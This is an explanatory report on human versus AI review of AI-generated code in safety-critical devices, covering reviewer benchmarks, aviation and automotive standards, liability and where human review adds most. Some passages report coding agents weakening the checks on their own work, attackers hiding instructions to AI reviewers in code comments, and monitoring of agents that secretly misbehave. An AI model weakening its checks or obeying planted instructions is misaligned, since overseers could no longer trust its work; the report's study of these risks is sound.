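Suppose a pump's software contains 1,000 faults and two checkers each miss 10% of them. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses 10 of the 100 faults that the first missed, so 1% of all the faults go undetected. If the second misses 50 of those 100, 5% go undetected.

The second checker's own miss rate is the same in both cases. In the second case it still misses 100 faults, 50 that the first also missed and 50 that the first caught. A manufacturer that tested the checkers separately would measure a miss rate of 10% for each and might expect a combined rate of 1%, when the actual rate was 5%. To measure the combined rate, it has to run both checkers on the same faults and count the ones that neither finds.

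*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 documents and programs written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6, each in a new session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

This result may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using different models. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and a cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The evidence is also weak because Song is the only author, some original records are missing and only ten of the 30 items were code. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

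### How well do AI reviewers find faults?

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 584 changes to real software projects, each known to have introduced a fault. The best systems found about a third of the faults, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. These results can't be compared with the laboratory experiment described earlier, in which people fixed 39% of hidden faults, because the faults were so different.

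An AI reviewer can find more faults by commenting on more things, but engineers then have to read more unhelpful comments. *CR-Bench* (2026), an earlier version of the same work, describes this trade-off and reports that engineers found that noisy comments reduced their productivity. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) gives figures for several systems. The last column below is calculated from the one before it.

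| AI reviewer | Known problems found | Comments that matched a known problem | Comments to read for each problem found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview, with various models | 12–20% | 25–38% | 3–4 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 23–29% | 7–8% | About 13 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 16% | About 6 |
| Codex | 5% | 28% | About 4 |

OpenCodeReview's developers ran this comparison, and their own system came out best overall. Some comments that matched no known problem may have been correct, so the true false-alarm rates could be lower than those in the table. But none of the systems found even a third of the known problems, so an engineer who gets no comments from an AI reviewer has learned very little about whether the code is safe.

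AI reviewers can still find faults that people have missed. Philipp notes that the most capable models already discover exploitable vulnerabilities, citing work by Google on existing software and a 2026 article from Germany's federal office for information security. Such discoveries don't show how many false reports engineers had to reject or how many vulnerabilities the models overlooked.

The faults in *CR-Bench-v2* give a better idea of the rate because they came from real changes that projects had accepted, so anyone who reviewed those changes had missed them. Suppose human reviewers catch 60 of the 100 faults in a pump's software, as in the earlier example, and an AI reviewer then finds a third of the other 40. About 27 would remain. The real benefit could be smaller, because the models' training data may include later repairs to these public projects. It would also shrink if engineers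 read less carefully once they knew an AI reviewer would check the code after them.

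## What do safety standards require of human-written and AI-generated code?

The main safety standards require evidence that code does what it should, and more evidence when a failure could do more harm. None of them requires a human author. A manufacturer can use AI-generated code if it checks that code as thoroughly as it would check an engineer's. To skip some of the checks, it must first show that the tool that generated the code is trustworthy, and there is no accepted way to do this for a large language model.

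### How DO-178C builds confidence

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets objectives that manufacturers must meet. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none.

Many objectives concern requirements. Engineers begin with high-level requirements, for example that an aircraft's spoilers (panels that reduce the wing's lift after landing) must not deploy in flight. They refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough to write code from, and record which requirement each piece of code implements. They can then find any function that is missing, as well as any code that has no requirement, which someone has to explain.

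At levels A to C, the manufacturer must also check the code against its low-level requirements, the design and the project's coding rules. This includes looking for numbers that could exceed their limits, as one did on Ariane 5. At level D, nobody has to review the code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Testers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run, which is called structural coverage. The spoiler code might contain this line:

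```c
if (on_ground && (throttle_idle || wheels_turning)) deploy_spoilers();
```

At level C, the tests must run every statement, so one test in which the spoilers deploy is enough. Level B also requires a test in which they stay closed. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. Four tests can do this:

| Test | On the ground | Throttle idle | Wheels turning | Spoilers deploy |
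|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the first condition, tests 1 and 3 only in the second, and tests 3 and 4 only in the third. Testing every combination would take eight tests.

Test coverage helps engineers find code that no requirement calls for. If the tests never run a line, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the line may not belong there. The destructive part of Davis Lu's kill switch would probably have shown up as untested code, because it would not run while his account was active. Coverage can also reveal features that a language model added without being asked.

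Coverage does not reveal missing code. The short sensor check described earlier can reach full coverage even if three of its four checks are missing. An agent could also raise coverage by reading the untested lines and writing tests that run them, but DO-178C requires tests to come from the requirements.

### Who counts as the author?

Requirements tracing and coverage work the same way for human-written and AI-generated code, but independence is harder to apply. For checks on code, independence means that someone other than the developer does the checking, or that a tool does an equivalent job. At level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require independence, compared with 18 at level B.

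If an engineer asks a model for the spoiler code, it is safer to treat the engineer as the developer and have a colleague review the code. The engineer's own review could be considered independent because the model wrote the code, but any misunderstanding of the requirement could affect both the engineer's request, and therefore the code, and the review. DO-178C dates from 2011 and doesn't address this case.

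If the colleague reviews the code with the same model that generated it, the manufacturer could meet the wording of the independence rule, but the code and its review could still share a common-mode fault.

### Qualify the tool or verify its output

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output in the usual way. Qualification means providing evidence that the tool is dependable enough to use like this. A manufacturer can therefore use an unqualified language model if engineers trace, review and test its code as if a person had written it.

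The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same approach to AI-based tools in general, without singling out tools that write code. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that a tool may not need qualification if its output is "fully and independently verified". If a safety-related activity relies on output without such verification, the manufacturer should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

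DO-330, the companion standard on tools, has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. The level depends on what the tool does and how dangerous a failure of the aircraft software would be.

| Software level | The tool produces code for the aircraft | The tool checks the software, and its results also justify skipping other work | The tool only checks the software |
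|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

If a language model's level A code went unchecked, the model would need to be qualified at TQL-1, which is about as demanding as level A. Its developer would have to write detailed requirements for the tool, trace them to the tool's own code and test that code thoroughly. TQL-5 requires the manufacturer to define what the tool must do and test whether it does so, but doesn't require details of the tool's internal design.

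Tools that check code need less rigorous qualification than tools that write it, because a checking tool can miss a fault but can't add one. A prover that checks AI-generated code is therefore much easier to qualify than the model that writes the code. DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, lets manufacturers use proofs in place of some reviews and tests.

An AI reviewer that only checked code would also fall under the lower levels. Its opaque internal design would matter less, but the manufacturer would still have to show that it reliably did the job it took over. A reviewer that finds a third of known faults will fail if that job is to find every departure from the requirements.

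### Why a rule-based generator is easier to qualify

Aircraft manufacturers already use qualified code generators. SCADE KCG, for example, translates diagrams of control logic into C and has qualification evidence for level A. Engineers who use it within its qualified limits can skip much of the review of the generated code, but they still have to check the diagram.

The generator's diagrams use a language with exact rules. If a diagram adds two inputs and limits the sum to 50, those rules determine what the code must do. The generator's developer can write a requirement for each kind of block and each way of connecting blocks, then test the translation. A request in English has no such rules, so if an engineer asks a model to "check that the reading is valid", nobody can write a complete test until someone decides what "valid" means.

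Charrier (2026), in *AI-Based Tooling*, asks whether an AI tool can earn certification credit without human involvement when its results are probabilistic. The lack of repeatability is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, because engineers can turn off the random choice between tokens. Tiny rounding differences on shared servers can still change the output. Even a perfectly repeatable model could write the same wrong function every time. It could also respond differently to two requests that mean the same thing, so testing its response to one would reveal little about its response to the other.

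Testing a large sample of requests would not solve this. If a model answers 3,000 typical requests without a dangerous error, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous errors is below about 1 in 1,000, provided the sample is representative and the errors are independent. At that rate, a flight control program with 2,000 functions could still contain two dangerous errors on average. The result would not apply to other kinds of request or to a new version of the model.

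Engineers can archive a rule-based generator and repeat its tests after an update. They can reliably do the same with a language model only if it runs on the company's own computers. Kirchner and Knoll chose a small local model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, to protect confidential automotive data. Running the model locally would also make it easier to archive, but the model would still lack exact rules for interpreting a request.

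TQL-1 also requires engineers to trace the tool's internal design, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) notes that people often cannot interpret such parameters. The passage is about neural networks inside aircraft, but a network that writes code has the same problem.

### The ISO 26262 calculation for braking code

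Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, engineers work out a tool confidence level (TCL) from two ratings. The first, tool impact, is TI2 if an error in the tool could put a fault into the car or hide one, and TI1 if not. The second is their confidence that the development process will prevent or detect such an error, rated TD1 for high, TD2 for medium and TD3 for low.

Suppose a language model writes an anti-lock function that releases a wheel's brake when the wheel turns much more slowly than the car is moving. The function mistakenly compares the wheel's speed in metres per second with the car's speed in kilometres per hour. When the car is travelling at 72 kilometres an hour, or 20 metres a second, the function compares 20 with 72. It calculates that a wheel turning normally is 72% too slow and releases its brake.

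An error in the model's code can reach the car, so the tool impact is TI2. The tool confidence level then depends on what the team does with the code. ISO 26262 doesn't set a detection rating for each process, so the ratings below are plausible judgements.

| Use of the model's braking code | Detection | Confidence level | Qualification needed for ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers review it against every requirement and run thorough tests | TD1, if they can justify high confidence | TCL1 | None |
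| Engineers run the tests but review only part of the code | TD2 | TCL2 | Yes |
| The team uses it once it compiles | TD3 | TCL3 | Yes |

The rating applies to a particular use of a tool, so the same model can be TCL1 in one use and TCL3 in another. A model used only to suggest names for meeting rooms would be TI1, and therefore TCL1, no matter how badly it worked.

For TCL2 or TCL3 at ASIL D, ISO 26262 highly recommends either testing the tool against its requirements or developing it under a safety standard. It gives a weaker recommendation to relying on a record of successful use or assessing how the vendor developed the tool. A manufacturer would have difficulty applying either highly recommended method to a general-purpose model, because the model has no complete requirements and its vendor probably didn't train it under a safety standard.

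Much therefore depends on whether the team can justify TD1. The standard doesn't define "high confidence" as a percentage. A test at realistic speeds would almost certainly expose the unit error, but it might not expose a missing check for an old wheel-speed reading. "An engineer will read it" is a weak argument on its own, given how many hidden faults people missed in the experiments on human review. The team would do better to list the errors the model could make and identify a check that catches each one.

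The team should also repeat the calculation if its checks change. If engineers start approving twice as many changes without reading them closely, TD1 may no longer be justified, and the model would then need qualification even though it has not changed.

ISO 26262 requires companies to employ competent people, but it doesn't require an estimate of how many of a human programmer's mistakes the checks will miss. A person could make the same unit error as an AI tool and rely on the same checks to catch it. A company that has to make this estimate for its AI tool may discover that its checks are also too weak for its engineers' code.

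### Tools in industrial plant and medical devices

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, sorts development tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as a plain text editor, produce nothing that can directly or indirectly contribute to the running program. T2 tools, such as test programs, can miss a fault but not add one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that can contribute to the running program.

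A language model that writes code seems to belong in T3, even if it is built into a text editor, because it determines what code is written. The manufacturer needs evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or manual. Without that evidence, the manufacturer must have effective ways to control failures that the tool's faults could cause. For a chemical plant's shutdown system, these could include independent tests and a mechanical relief valve.

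IEC 62304, the medical device standard, has no equivalent of the ISO 26262 calculation. It requires manufacturers to verify each software unit for classes B and C, and to control tools that could affect the software. A company that uses a model to write pump code would have a hard time arguing that the model cannot affect the pump's software. Medical companies commonly follow ISO 13485 as well, a quality standard that requires them to validate the software used in their quality system in proportion to the risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made ISO 13485 part of its rules in February 2026.

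### AI-written code and AI inside the product

Most of the recent guidance on AI concerns models that run inside a product. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after landing. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and direction from camera images, and the autopilot acts on the estimate. The paper treats the system as level A.

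Engineers cannot trace each of that network's parameters to a requirement. Paul and colleagues instead build arguments that the system has three properties: its definition captures what people need it to do, it matches that definition under foreseeable conditions, and it has no unacceptable effects. The FAA sponsored the work, but the findings are not FAA policy.

If a language model only wrote the autopilot's ordinary steering code, engineers could check that code as usual. Guidance on training images or on changes in a network's performance during flight would be of little help to them.

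EASA's first proposed AI rules, published in November 2025, mainly concern this other field. They cover AI systems trained on data, with generative AI due to follow, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a further draft of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more automated operations, including some with no person present. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists AI-based tools as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027.

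The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices concerns AI functions inside the device. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is also mainly about AI that runs inside the product, in this case road vehicles.

### What regulators and committees have published about tools

The FAA's most relevant statement, in its 2024 roadmap, is that companies are responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". The agency also regards AI as an algorithm or computer that cannot be accountable for anything. It does not appear to have published anything more specific about AI-generated code since.

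The agency considers language models a promising way to improve software development, testing and requirements tracing. It doesn't assume that human work is safer, and it makes research on the models a high priority because people already make mistakes in these tasks. It also warns that a model can invent material or fail to meet some criteria.

For industrial systems, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI that helps develop one. It gives guidance, not mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, keeps the distinction. Its scope, as published by the British standards body BSI, includes AI used to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions".

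The draft could eventually give manufacturers a method for qualifying AI tools. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists an appendix to the draft on classifying and qualifying these tools. But the document was still a draft in June 2026, so manufacturers could not yet rely on it as an accepted way to qualify a tool.

MISRA C has provisions for automatically generated code, which were designed for rule-based generators. They relax some rules that mainly keep code readable, since engineers may never read a generator's output. That reasoning doesn't apply to language model code that must pass human review, so manufacturers should probably hold such code to the rules for handwritten code.

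### Do the standards demand a human author?

The claim has some basis in the standards' history. The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) describes DO-178C as a set of processes to "minimize errors through human actions in design, implementation and verification". The standard was evidently written with the expectation that people would do most of the work.

But AIA also explains that DO-330 lets tools perform those processes if qualification shows they do so as well as a person would. RTCA, which publishes both standards, has a supplement on model-based development, in which tools may generate code from diagrams. These documents imply that a human doesn't have to write every line.

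The FAA and EASA recognise DO-178C as an acceptable way to comply with their rules, but a manufacturer can propose another. Slides from EASA and the FAA describe a method for evaluating alternative standards. Most manufacturers follow DO-178C because regulators know it and a new method would need its own justification.

If the AI model is not qualified, the manufacturer has to verify the code it generates at levels A to C, and today this usually means that people read at least some of it. The standards allow a qualified tool or a proof to replace part of that reading. Petrovic and colleagues found that automotive workflows using generative AI also usually include a human expert.

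### Who is responsible when someone is hurt?

Responsibility falls on companies and people, because a model cannot pay compensation or answer to a court. The manufacturer is usually the first to face a claim, because it chose the tool, approved the code and sold the product.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or separately. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If AI-generated code causes a pump to give a patient an overdose, the manufacturer can be liable even if its engineers reviewed the code properly. The same rules would apply if an engineer had written the code.

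A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Test results, review records and a record of which model generated the code would therefore be useful in court as well as in certification.

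A manufacturer can generally defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be difficult to use for a missing sensor check or a unit error, since engineers have known about both for decades.

The liability of the company that supplied the model is less clear. A supplier of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer, but the pump contains the code the coding assistant wrote, not the assistant itself. Courts may have to decide whether that makes the assistant's vendor a component supplier. Until they do, a pump manufacturer that wants the vendor to share the cost will probably have to negotiate this in its contract.

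## Should humans keep reviewing AI-generated code, and where does their review add most?

Humans should keep reviewing AI-generated code in safety-critical systems, but they will probably prevent more harm by examining requirements, interfaces and tests than by reading every line. AI reviewers have improved quickly and already find many bugs that people miss, but they help much less when the code correctly implements a dangerous requirement.

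### The argument for ending mandatory review

In June 2026, Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argued that companies should stop requiring a person to approve every change. He claims that coding agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, and that human approval of agent-written code gives little real assurance and cannot keep up with the agents' output.

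The purposes he has in mind are finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of what is changing. An agent can compare a change with the whole file, its history and all its tests, and write an explanation for colleagues. A person who faces hundreds of plausible lines tends to approve them because they look right and the tests pass. Developers at large organisations also spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for comments.

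Monperrus would have an independent agent review each change and call in a person only when the agent is uncertain or the change crosses a risk threshold. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. These exceptions cover most of the code in an infusion pump or a brake controller, so his argument does not support removing people from safety-critical work, though it does raise the question of what they should do there.

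The paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair reported bugs in Python projects. Those agents start with a description of the bug, whereas a reviewer doesn't know whether the code has a bug.

### Can agents serve every purpose of review?

The best evidence on finding defects comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They collected 1,000 past changes from 98 public projects, each containing a bug that people had found during review or after merging. AI reviewers examined each project as it stood at the time, without being told that there was a bug. A reviewer passed if one of its five most important comments identified the bug.

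| When people found the bug | Original human review | Claude Opus 5 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| During review | 100%, by definition | 79.6% | 100% |
| After merging | 0%, by definition | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| All bugs | 50% | 71.9% | 82.1% |

The human figure of 50% reflects how the researchers chose the bugs, so it does not show that Claude Opus 5 is a better reviewer than a person. The model found almost two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but it also missed a fifth of the bugs they had caught. Without the human reviewers, the share of these bugs that escaped would have risen from 17.9% to 28.1%.

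The combined figure depends on people reviewing just as well when they can see an AI reviewer's comments. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which such comments drew expert developers' attention to minor problems. The experts did not find more of the serious problems, and they saved no time.

AI reviewers are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months before Opus 5, found 47.7% of the bugs. But results depend on the test, and the systems in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found only about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Yang and colleagues also tested AI reviewers on 800 changes from two large private code collections, where results were up to 25.5% worse. Only 23% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects. Similarly, *CR-Bench* reports that agents missed defects when finding them required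 knowledge of the system's environment or of other software it depended on. Embedded code often has both problems, and Yang and colleagues tested no C or C++.

After allowing for other differences between the bugs, human reviewers were better than AI agents at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs.

Human reviewers still seem to contribute more than AI agents to shared understanding. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that more than 95% of agents' comments concerned defects or code improvements, while human reviewers also asked questions, discussed testing and passed on knowledge. Developers adopted 56.5% of the changes people suggested and 16.6% of those agents suggested. Part of that gap may arise because it is easier to ignore a program than a colleague. Monperrus accepts that conversations between engineers would decline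 without review and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring.

### Does human approval give little assurance?

The laboratory evidence partly supports Monperrus, since people fixed only 39% of the hidden faults in an agent's code and were usually confident about the ones they missed. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found a similar weakness in how they approve an agent's actions, such as running a command. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, so warnings alone probably won't solve the problem.

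Monperrus also predicts that reviewing agents' code will become a formality. The record from public projects is hard to interpret. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written changes. But for 40.1% of the agent-written changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. If that developer counts as the author, agent-written changes get less independent review than human-written ones; otherwise, they get more. Duma and colleagues counted a human reviewer on only about 30% of AI-written changes, so the results depend heavily on the sample and the definitions.

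AI can give reviewers much more code to check. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average reviewer ended up with twice as many changes to review. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) argues that reviewing everything at the usual speed can use up all the time AI saves, while reviewing nothing leaves regulators without evidence of human oversight. To keep the workload manageable, a pump manufacturer can limit how much code its AI agents submit. This would probably delay a pump less than a website, because hardware tests and certification take time however quickly the code is ready.

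Whether review is worth the money also depends on how much harm a fault could do. If reading a change costs $200 and reveals one extra fault in every 100 changes, each extra fault found costs $20,000. The owner of a website might prefer to repair the fault after release, but $20,000 is a small expense for a manufacturer that could face a recall or a patient's death.

Monperrus concedes that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the code's author, or silently approve a change when it should report doubt. He also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewer in the code, for example in a comment in another supplier's sensor driver, and that nobody has a complete defence against this. His main remedy for missed defects is to require several agents to agree. That helps with errors that only one agent makes, but the programs in the N-version experiment with coding agents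 often failed on the same inputs.

### Which human contributions require reading every line?

Rob Alexander of the University of York argues that human work has value beyond finding bugs, because engineers learn new things about a system when they analyse hazards, set requirements and analyse accidents. In his view, this learning matters more than the documents they produce, and nobody can tell from a finished document how much the engineers learned. A model could produce a convincing list of a pump's hazards without the engineers learning anything about the pump. Alexander thinks generative AI may be useful in this work but urges great caution.

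His argument supports human hazard analysis more than human code reading, though he is not writing about code review. Lutz's advice to identify hazards early and Leveson's warning about software-controlled backups also concern the whole machine more than individual lines of code.

| What people contribute | Does it require reading every line? |
|---|---|
| Blind spots that differ from the model's | Largely yes, because a reader cannot notice a fault in a line they skip. Independent tests provide some of the same protection. |
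| Knowledge of the physical system | No. Engineers can apply it to hazards, interfaces and test conditions. |
| Noticing that a requirement is wrong | No. The code may match the requirement perfectly. |
| Accountability | No, but the person needs good evidence and the power to refuse. |

In the monograph *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) argues that an approver who cannot reject or narrow a change has responsibility without control. She recommends testing the approval process by sending a real rejection through it.

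### A healthcare platform built without reading the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a case in which reading the code was not an option. An operator with no formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build a platform she could not have written herself. A healthcare practice now relies on it for scheduling, payroll and help with taking notes. The researchers interviewed her twice and checked her account against six months of project records where they could.

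The operator described each feature and approved a plan before an agent wrote any code. The project's tests then ran, and a separate agent that had not seen the original conversation reviewed the change. The operator tried the result on a private copy of the platform and decided whether to release it. She also decided which lessons went into the rulebook that the agent reread at the start of every session. The agents could not reach production data. The operator therefore controlled the goals, the agents' access and the decisions with lasting effects.

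This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved properly, but the clearest failures were in parts she could not. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 100 checks should run, 90 return a result and 88 pass, it would show 98% instead of 88%. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

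The operator learned to distrust a test that had never failed, so she had the agents recreate a known failure and confirm that the test caught it. The researchers found that her checks covered 69 of 84 items on established lists of security concerns, although this does not show that the platform was secure.

This account covers a single case, and it may be too favourable because the operator helped design both the process and the product. The agents that reviewed code also came from the same model family as the one that wrote it. The platform schedules appointments and does not control treatment, so its failures were less dangerous than a pump's would be. But a pump has more properties that nobody can see in normal use. For example, an overdose alarm may stay silent for years without anyone knowing whether it works.

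### Where should human attention go?

No study has compared all the points at which people can review AI-generated code, so the order below is a judgement about where an extra hour of an engineer's time would prevent the most harm, assuming the usual automatic checks already run.

| Point of review | Evidence | Cheaper help | Basis for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazards and requirements | Misunderstood requirements caused many of the spacecraft faults Lutz studied, and MCAS appears to have met its requirements | A model suggests further hazards after engineers have made their own list | Fairly strong, but mostly from aerospace |
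| 2. Specification against the governing standard | Two faults survived Philipp's proofs because the proofs did not cover the values concerned | Official tests, or a trial with another supplier's software | One experiment and judgement |
| 3. Interfaces and timing | Therac-25 and Ariane 5; AI reviewers do worse when a bug is not visible in the changed lines | Automatic comparison of both sides of an interface, and timing tests on the device | Clear danger, but the exact place is judgement |
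| 4. Integrity of tests and proofs | Agents weakened checks in Philipp's experiment, and an audit stopped silently in the healthcare case | Planted faults that the tests must catch; missing results count as failures | Two cases and judgement |
| 5. Grants of access | PocketOS, and the hasty approvals that Wu and colleagues found | Narrow permissions that expire | Incidents, a survey and judgement |
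| 6. Line-by-line reading | People miss many faults but catch some that AI reviewers miss | Static analysis, AI reviewers and reading only selected parts | Experiments on ordinary software |
| 7. Release | Volkswagen's managers approved illegal software; CrowdStrike now releases updates in stages | An automatic block when evidence is missing | Mostly judgement |

Release comes last because the approver can only act on evidence from earlier work, so an extra hour of review there reveals little, though a person still has to make the decision. Access ranks fifth because engineers can set most permissions once, and the computer then enforces them. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers wanted agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

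The order would change for a project with weak tests and no proofs, where reading the code may be the only serious check. The order matters less for short, critical functions, because an engineer can read them in a few minutes.

Engineers already seem to be moving away from reading code line by line. Those interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said they used to inspect finished code but now supervise the architecture and check whether a change suits its context. In AUMOVIO's pilot, the developers ran the automatic checker on their own code as well as the assistant's.

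### Which changes need a full reading?

A manufacturer can run automatic checks on every change and send the riskier ones to a person, which engineers call risk-based escalation. Jarmak cites a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues in which sending only selected cases to people detected about 15% more misbehaviour than spreading the same oversight across all cases. The experiment concerned agents that secretly misbehaved, so the figure may not apply to code review.

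Suppose agents make 10,000 changes, of which 20 contain a dangerous fault. An automatic monitor flags 70% of the dangerous changes and 1% of the others. Engineers who review only the flagged changes then read 14 dangerous changes and about 100 harmless ones. If they read 114 changes chosen at random instead, they would have about a one in five chance of seeing at least one dangerous change.

But the monitor misses six dangerous changes. A random sample of 100 unflagged changes would almost certainly contain none of them, so the company could wrongly conclude that the monitor misses nothing. Jarmak recommends sampling the kinds of change where the monitor is most likely to fail. The company can also plant faults and count how many the monitor flags.

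The rules for escalating a change should consider what it can affect as well as its integrity level, because the assigned level can be wrong. Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, and code with a low integrity level can overwrite memory that a critical function uses.

An approval form is more useful if it includes questions whose answers someone else can check, such as "which test shows that the alarm still sounds if the sensor stops?", because a box marked "reviewed" is easy to tick. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, which Jarmak also cites, measures that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the most effective measures the worst ratings, so a company that judges its review process by how much engineers like it may remove its most effective parts.

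### A change to a pump's overdose alarm

Suppose nurses complain that an infusion pump's overdose alarm sounds whenever the flow rises for a moment. The manufacturer writes a new requirement: the alarm must sound when the measured flow has been more than 10% above the ordered rate for 30 seconds. A coding agent produces this:

```c
/* runs every 100 ms; both rates in ml/h */
void check_overdose(int measured, int ordered)
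{
    if (measured * 10 > ordered * 11) over_ms += 100;
    else over_ms = 0;
    if (over_ms >= 30000) sound_alarm();
}
```

Machines can do much of the checking. A prover can confirm that the alarm sounds after 300 consecutive high readings. Engineers can change the 30,000 in the code to 300,000 and see whether the tests fail. A trial on a real pump can show whether the function runs every 100 milliseconds. If another part of the program calls it only once a second, the alarm will take five minutes to sound, even though every line of the function is correct.

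A dangerous pump can pass all these checks because the requirement is wrong. If the pump delivers 500 millilitres an hour when the doctor ordered 5, the patient receives about 4.2 millilitres, or 50 minutes' worth of the drug, in the 30 seconds before the alarm sounds. If the flow repeatedly runs too high for 29 seconds and then drops to normal for one second, the alarm never sounds, because each normal reading resets the timer.

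An engineer and a clinician have to decide what the alarm is meant to prevent. They might base it on the extra volume delivered. With an invented limit of 0.2 millilitres, the alarm would sound after about 1.5 seconds at 500 millilitres an hour, and after 12 minutes at 6 millilitres an hour. The right limit depends on the drug. They also have to decide what happens when the flow sensor fails, and whether the pump should stop as well as sound the alarm. A model could list these questions, but the manufacturer needs people who know the patients and the device to answer them and take responsibility for the answers.

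An engineer who did not write the request should read this function in any case, because it is short and a failure could kill someone. Full reading of the surrounding code would cost more. The manufacturer could require it if any of these happened:

- The change also touches the dose calculation, the code that stops the pump, or memory that either of them uses.
- The agent edited a test, a specification or a proof that checks its own work.
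- The tests still pass after someone deliberately breaks the alarm.
- The code contains a limit or a time that no requirement gives.
- The change affects the order in which tasks run, or how often they run.
- An AI reviewer reports a serious fault, or two reviewers disagree about one.
- The change is too large for an engineer to explain from the requirements.

These triggers are proposals based on the failures described earlier, and nobody has tested them as a set. If most changes to the pump set off at least one of them, the manufacturer should probably make the changes smaller before it relaxes the rules.

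### Do reviewers lose their skill if they stop writing code?

Escalation relies on people who can still recognise a fault when a difficult case reaches them. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in industrial control. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators familiar with a system, then leaves them to handle the rare emergencies. Jarmak applies her point to coding agents.

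Part of the loss is immediate, because people understand code less well when they did not write it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers complete one small task by hand and another with a language model. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a third that the participants had never seen.

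| Code | Planted errors found | Average time to search it |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with a language model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The last row is closest to the situation of a colleague reviewing an agent's change. In that condition, participants also wrongly marked more correct code as faulty. The model saved them about ten minutes of programming, but they spent only half a minute longer searching for errors and found fewer of them. The gap may be larger in a real pump's software, since each task involved only a single function.

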